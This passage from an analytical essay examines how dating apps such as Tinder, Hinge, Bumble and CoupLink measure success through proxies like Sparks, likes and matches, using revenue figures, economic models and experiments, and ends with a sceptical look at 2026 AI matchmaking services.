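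The company's descriptions have been more positive than its figures. In August, Match Group (2026) told investors that through July both measures had moved "substantially higher" year over year. By the later count, Sparks were still down 1% in July.

### Why a conversation is still a proxy

Six exchanges are better evidence of interest than a like, but they don't show that anyone met. Tinder records a Spark for two people who write to each other every day for a month and never meet, but not for a pair who go for coffee after two messages.

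Hinge is testing Date Ideas, a feature that lets users propose an activity and a time at the start so that matches can meet sooner. If it works, some couples will need fewer messages before they meet, so a company that judged it by Sparks could mistake the improvement for a failure.

The ranking may also start to favor people who are good at talking and little else, with romance scammers as an extreme case. The previous section described the same risk for long messages.

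Some of Tinder's other reported successes rest on even weaker measures. In internal tests of Learning Mode, which adjusts suggestions while people swipe, new female users were more likely to return within their first week, according to 91mobiles' *Tinder unveils AI-powered matching, live events, and new social modes* (2026). The tests covered 14 million users, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that more users went on dates. In a pilot of Tinder Events in Los Angeles, 71% of eligible active users aged 18 to 24 "engaged with" the events tab, but that figure doesn't measure how many went to an event.

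Match Group also reported that women who swiped on profiles with astrology cards were more likely to reach a Spark than women who swiped on profiles without them. The cards may have given people something to talk about. Or women who enjoy astrology may be more willing to chat, in which case showing the cards to everyone else wouldn't help.

### What Tinder gave up, and what it got back

Tinder tried some of its changes in Australia first, under the name Project Aurora. Match Group (2026) reported in February that the project had produced encouraging signs on engagement and "real-world outcomes", and had cost less revenue than expected. The only result it gave a figure for was monthly users in Australia, which were down 12% year over year in January 2025 and down 9% in December.

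Australia's improvement of three percentage points was the same size as Tinder's improvement across all countries, where the annual decline in monthly users shrank from 10% in March 2025 to 7% in March 2026. The months don't line up exactly, but there is no sign in the published figures that Australia did better than other countries.

The cost is easier to estimate. In late 2025, Match Group (2025) set aside $50 million for testing "user-first features", marketing and international expansion, without saying how much would go to each. It later estimated that testing changes to the user experience had reduced Tinder's revenue by about $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, and it expected a further $10 million reduction in the second. These losses are about 1% and 2% of Tinder's quarterly revenue from users. A company that cared only about the current quarter would not have given up this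 revenue, but the amounts are small for Tinder, which kept 51% of its first-quarter revenue as operating profit, by the company's own adjusted measure.

Rascoff expects the money back. He argues that more Sparks will improve retention and word of mouth, which will bring in users and eventually revenue. This is the favourable case in the revenue model, where fewer people leave out of frustration. The results for the whole group, compared with a year earlier, don't yet show it:

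| Quarter | Revenue | Change | Paying users | Change | Monthly revenue per paying user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $878m | +2% | 13.8m | −5% | $20.72 |
| Q1 2026 | $864m | +4% | 13.5m | −5% | $20.90 |
| Q2 2026 | $853m | −1% | 13.3m | −6% | $21.13 |
| Q3 2026 | $891m | −2.5% | 13.8m | −5% | $21.19 |

Match Group kept losing paying users but largely made up for it by earning more from each one. FinancialContent reported that revenue per paying user rose only 3% in the third quarter, too little to offset the loss of users. Tinder's paying users were down 8% at the end of 2025 and 5% in each of the next two quarters.

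It is too early to call the strategy a commercial failure. The new ranking had been running for only about three months when the third quarter ended. Match Group's revenue also suffered because Apple removed Azar, another of the group's apps, from its store from February to April 2026. Match Group had expected Azar's troubles to cost $20 million in the second quarter, more than the $11 million drop in the whole group's revenue.

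There are early signs of the chain Rascoff describes. In March, Tinder's user retention was 1% higher than a year earlier, after several years of decline, and new registrations were up 1%. Umoh reports that matches have risen by 14%. But retention is an awkward measure of success because it also falls when users leave after finding a partner, which is known as positive churn.

### Hinge's question about dates

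In 2018, Hinge went further than counting messages by introducing a prompt called We Met. After two people exchange phone numbers in the app, Hinge privately asks each whether they went on a date and whether the other was the type of person they would like to see again. The company uses the answers to improve its recommendations. Of the measures big apps are known to use, this is the closest to a hindsight rating.

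Many people don't answer Hinge's questions about their dates, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose Hinge's users go on 100 dates and enjoy 50 of them. If people answer after 40% of the good dates and 20% of the others, Hinge hears about 20 good dates and 10 bad ones, and would calculate a success rate of 67% instead of 50%. This bias would matter less for comparing two rankings, as long as people answered at similar rates under both. Hinge could run that comparison, but it does not appear to have published one.

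The prompt also misses people who meet without exchanging numbers in the app, and it asks too early to learn about relationships.

Hinge has also tried to get people to finish the conversations they start. Since 2024, it has stopped users with eight or more messages awaiting a reply from making new matches until they answer some or end the chats. If Maya has eight men waiting, she can't match with Omar until she clears some of those chats, so she has room for him when they do match. She could clear them all by ending the chats, which would at least let the men know she won't be replying. Because the rule makes users reply or end chats, a higher reply rate would be partly automatic. A better test would be whether users under the limit went on more dates.

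In 2026, Hinge began testing Signals, a badge for users who complete their profiles, answer messages and have what the company considers meaningful conversations. Match Group says early results show better "dating outcomes" but gives no figures. It also told investors that features like this create opportunities to charge users later. If users could buy the badge, it would no longer be evidence of effort, much like a purchased Rose.

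Hinge's revenue from users rose by 28% in the first quarter of 2026, and its number of paying users rose by 15%. So a company can say its purpose is to get people out on dates and still make plenty of money. But Hinge was also raising its revenue per user and expanding into new countries, so its growth doesn't show that its users go on better dates.

### Why fewer choices can help

Hanna Halaburda, Mikołaj Piskorski and Pınar Yıldırım showed in *Competing by Restricting Choice* (2018) why people might pay extra for a restriction like Hinge's chat limit. In their model, when an app shows people more potential partners, Maya can choose from more men, but each of those men can also choose from more women, so her favourite is less likely to choose her.

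An example with invented numbers shows who gains and who loses. A man who sees one woman likes her 80% of the time. If he sees two, he likes at least one of them 96% of the time, but he can pursue only one, so each woman has a 48% chance of being pursued. Maya hates being single and would go out with anyone, while Nina is content on her own and would go out with only one man in five.

| | Chance that she sees a man she would accept | Chance that he chooses her | Chance of a match |
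|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, everyone sees one person | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Maya, everyone sees two | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Nina, everyone sees one person | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Nina, everyone sees two | 36% | 48% | 17% |

With two men to choose from, Maya can pick the better one. If men's suitability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average suitability of her pick rises from 0.5 to 0.67. But this doesn't make up for the lost matches, so her expected outcome falls from 0.40 (0.8 × 0.5) to 0.32 (0.48 × 0.67). Nina does slightly better with more choice. Halaburda and colleagues conclude that people like Maya will pay more for an app that restricts choice, while people like Nina prefer an unrestricted one. Both apps can therefore survive, even though larger pools usually attract more users. The model may explain why eHarmony could show its members so few people and charge more than its rivals.

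The benefit comes from restricting how many profiles everybody sees. If only Maya looked at fewer profiles, the men would still compare her with just as many women. An app can therefore offer a benefit that a user can't easily get on her own. The model doesn't show which limit is right or whether the resulting couples last.

In 2026, Bumble dropped its best-known restriction, which let only the woman send the first message in matches between a man and a woman. It also gave people 72 hours to reply instead of 24. Fortune (2026) argues that the rule gave women little control over what followed and did nothing about lazy messages, and that many women had come to find it a burden. Revenue from the Bumble app fell by almost 15% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the number of paying users fell by almost 17%. These declines came before the new design could be judged, so they are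 not evidence against it. They are also only weak evidence against the old rule, because Bumble had grown for years while it was in force.

### Two virtual roses

Better evidence supports limiting how many signals of interest users can send. In *Propose with a Rose?* (2015), the economists Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle report a field experiment with a South Korean online dating company. Participants could ask up to ten people for a date. Most could attach a virtual rose to two of their requests, while a randomly chosen fifth had eight roses. The roses were free, so the only drawback to using one was that the participant could not send it to somebody else.

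Attaching a rose raised the chance that the recipient would accept by about a fifth. The gain came mainly when the sender was more desirable than the recipient. This makes sense if people doubt that a very popular person is serious about them. If Tom is very popular, Nina may assume that he writes to everyone, but attaching a rose shows otherwise because he has only two to give.

Participants with eight roses got more acceptances than those with two, but this doesn't show that an app should give everyone eight. Recipients couldn't tell whether a sender had eight roses or two, so roses from the fifth of participants who had eight were as credible as the scarcer roses from everyone else. If all participants could put roses on eight of their ten requests, a rose would mean very little.

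The experiment assigned extra roses at random, which makes it one of the few on dating design that support a causal conclusion. It shows that scarcity makes interest believable, but it followed people only until they accepted a request, so it doesn't show whether the dates went well.

### From likes to matches on CoupLink

CoupLink, the app in the Japanese study that capped women's expected matches, treats each user's chance of getting at least one match as one of its most important measures. It does this because it believes that getting a match strongly affects users' satisfaction and retention.

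Sekiya and colleagues simulated two simple rankings on the same users. One ranked women by how likely each man was to like them. The other ranked them by the chance of a match, much as the app's existing recommender does. Under the second ranking, women received 31% fewer likes, but the number of matches tripled. An app that judged the rankings by likes would have chosen the one that produced a third as many matches.

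The app's live records show how ranking by matches, the better target, also fails. Before the experiment, the most sought-after 0.1% of recipients, counted day by day, received 4.6% of all recommendations. These recipients, who were not necessarily the most attractive people on the app, stood out because they returned an unusually large share of the likes they got, which a ranking by matches rewards. But after matching, they exchanged messages only about a third as often as other recipients did.

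The cap took some attention away from them. The app's prediction of the average woman's chance of a match on a given day then rose, as the simulation had suggested, by 0.4 percentage points. The actual rise over the next two weeks was 0.3 points, which could have been due to chance, and messaging did not improve even when the researchers left out the top 0.1%. CoupLink could presumably do better by ranking on the chance that two people exchange messages, as Tinder now does, but it would still have to find out whether those people ever meet.

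### Services that don't depend on subscriptions

A government that wants more marriages has no reason to keep people single. Tokyo's metropolitan government, worried about Japan's low birth rate, opened a matchmaking app in 2024. Users have to prove they are single, document their income, attend an interview and declare that they are looking for someone to marry. They pay one modest fee for two years, so the city earns nothing extra if they take longer to find a partner in that time.

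Checks like these deter married people and scammers, which commercial apps struggle to do. But people willing to gather documents and sit through an interview in order to marry are more likely than most to marry anyway, so a count of weddings wouldn't show how much the matching helped. The city could measure that by admitting some applicants, chosen at random, a year later than the others and comparing the two groups.

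A public matchmaker can have its own bias. In 1984, Singapore's government set up the Social Development Unit to bring single university graduates together, because it feared that educated women were not marrying and having children. It added a separate body for non-graduates the next year, and the two did not merge until 2009. The state did not profit from people's loneliness, but at first it prioritized marriages between graduates. An official service also has little to offer people who want a relationship without marriage.

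Two university matchmaking schemes have little reason to keep people coming back. Harvard students have run Datamatch, a free Valentine's Day questionnaire, since the 1990s. Two Stanford students started the Marriage Pact as a class project in 2017, and it has since spread to many other campuses. It gives each participant one name a year. Both schemes rely on questionnaires, which did not predict attraction between particular speed-daters. Their advantages may instead be that everyone takes part at once, that participants already share a campus, and that a single name is hard to ignore.

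Charging for results changes a commercial service's incentives more directly. Breeze, the Dutch app that arranges dates without a chat, charges users for each date, so it has to get people to meet, which a subscription app does not. But per-date fees don't reward Breeze for finding users a partner quickly. If a good ranking finds Maya a partner after four dates and a poor one takes ten, Breeze earns two and a half times as much with the poor one, provided she doesn't give up first.

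Many Japanese marriage agencies charge a large fee when a client gets engaged, on top of joining and monthly fees. Their staff follow clients closely enough to know when that happens, whereas commissions are impractical for an app because it can't easily find out. The agency earns the fee for an engagement, whether or not the marriage is happy, so a matchmaker has some reason to hurry a hesitant client, though an agency that cares about its reputation also has a reason not to.

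### The AI matchmakers of 2026

Several new services use AI to choose one person at a time instead of offering a deck to swipe through. Ditto texts American college students a proposed match with a time and place to meet. Known interviews its users by voice, often for longer than people would spend on a form, and then makes introductions. Bumble has announced Bee, an assistant meant to learn what people want through conversation and suggest partners. Justin McLeod left Hinge at the end of 2025 to found Overtone, another AI and voice service, with Match Group's backing.

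Grindr's version, Edge, assesses compatibility and recommends dates for $120 a month. Fewer than 10% of Grindr's users pay for a subscription, and Marketplace reports that Grindr's chief executive, George Arison, described the price as a deliberate attempt to attract more premium customers. Like other apps that charge monthly, Grindr has a financial reason to prefer that subscribers search for longer, however good the software is.

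These are mostly aims, and the few results come from the companies themselves. Known reported that 80% of the introductions in its early San Francisco tests led to dates in person, a far higher share than on a swiping app. The comparison is unfair because people who will talk to a machine about their love life for half an hour are unusually keen to meet someone, and a service that makes one introduction at a time gives them no other matches to pursue. The percentage would also be inflated if Known counted only introductions that both people had already accepted.

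OkCupid's blind dates suggested that people enjoy the company of many they would have rejected based on a profile, so a service could do good just by persuading its users to meet in person. But that benefit would come from the meetings, not from the AI's judgement of who suits whom.

The companies are well placed to tell the two apart. A service that arranges a date has a record of who was supposed to meet, when and where, and can ask both people about it the next day. It could let its AI choose partners for half its users and choose partners for the other half at random from the people who met their basic requirements. If 60% of the first group and 58% of the second wanted another date, the hours of interviews would have added almost nothing. None of these services appears to have published such a comparison.
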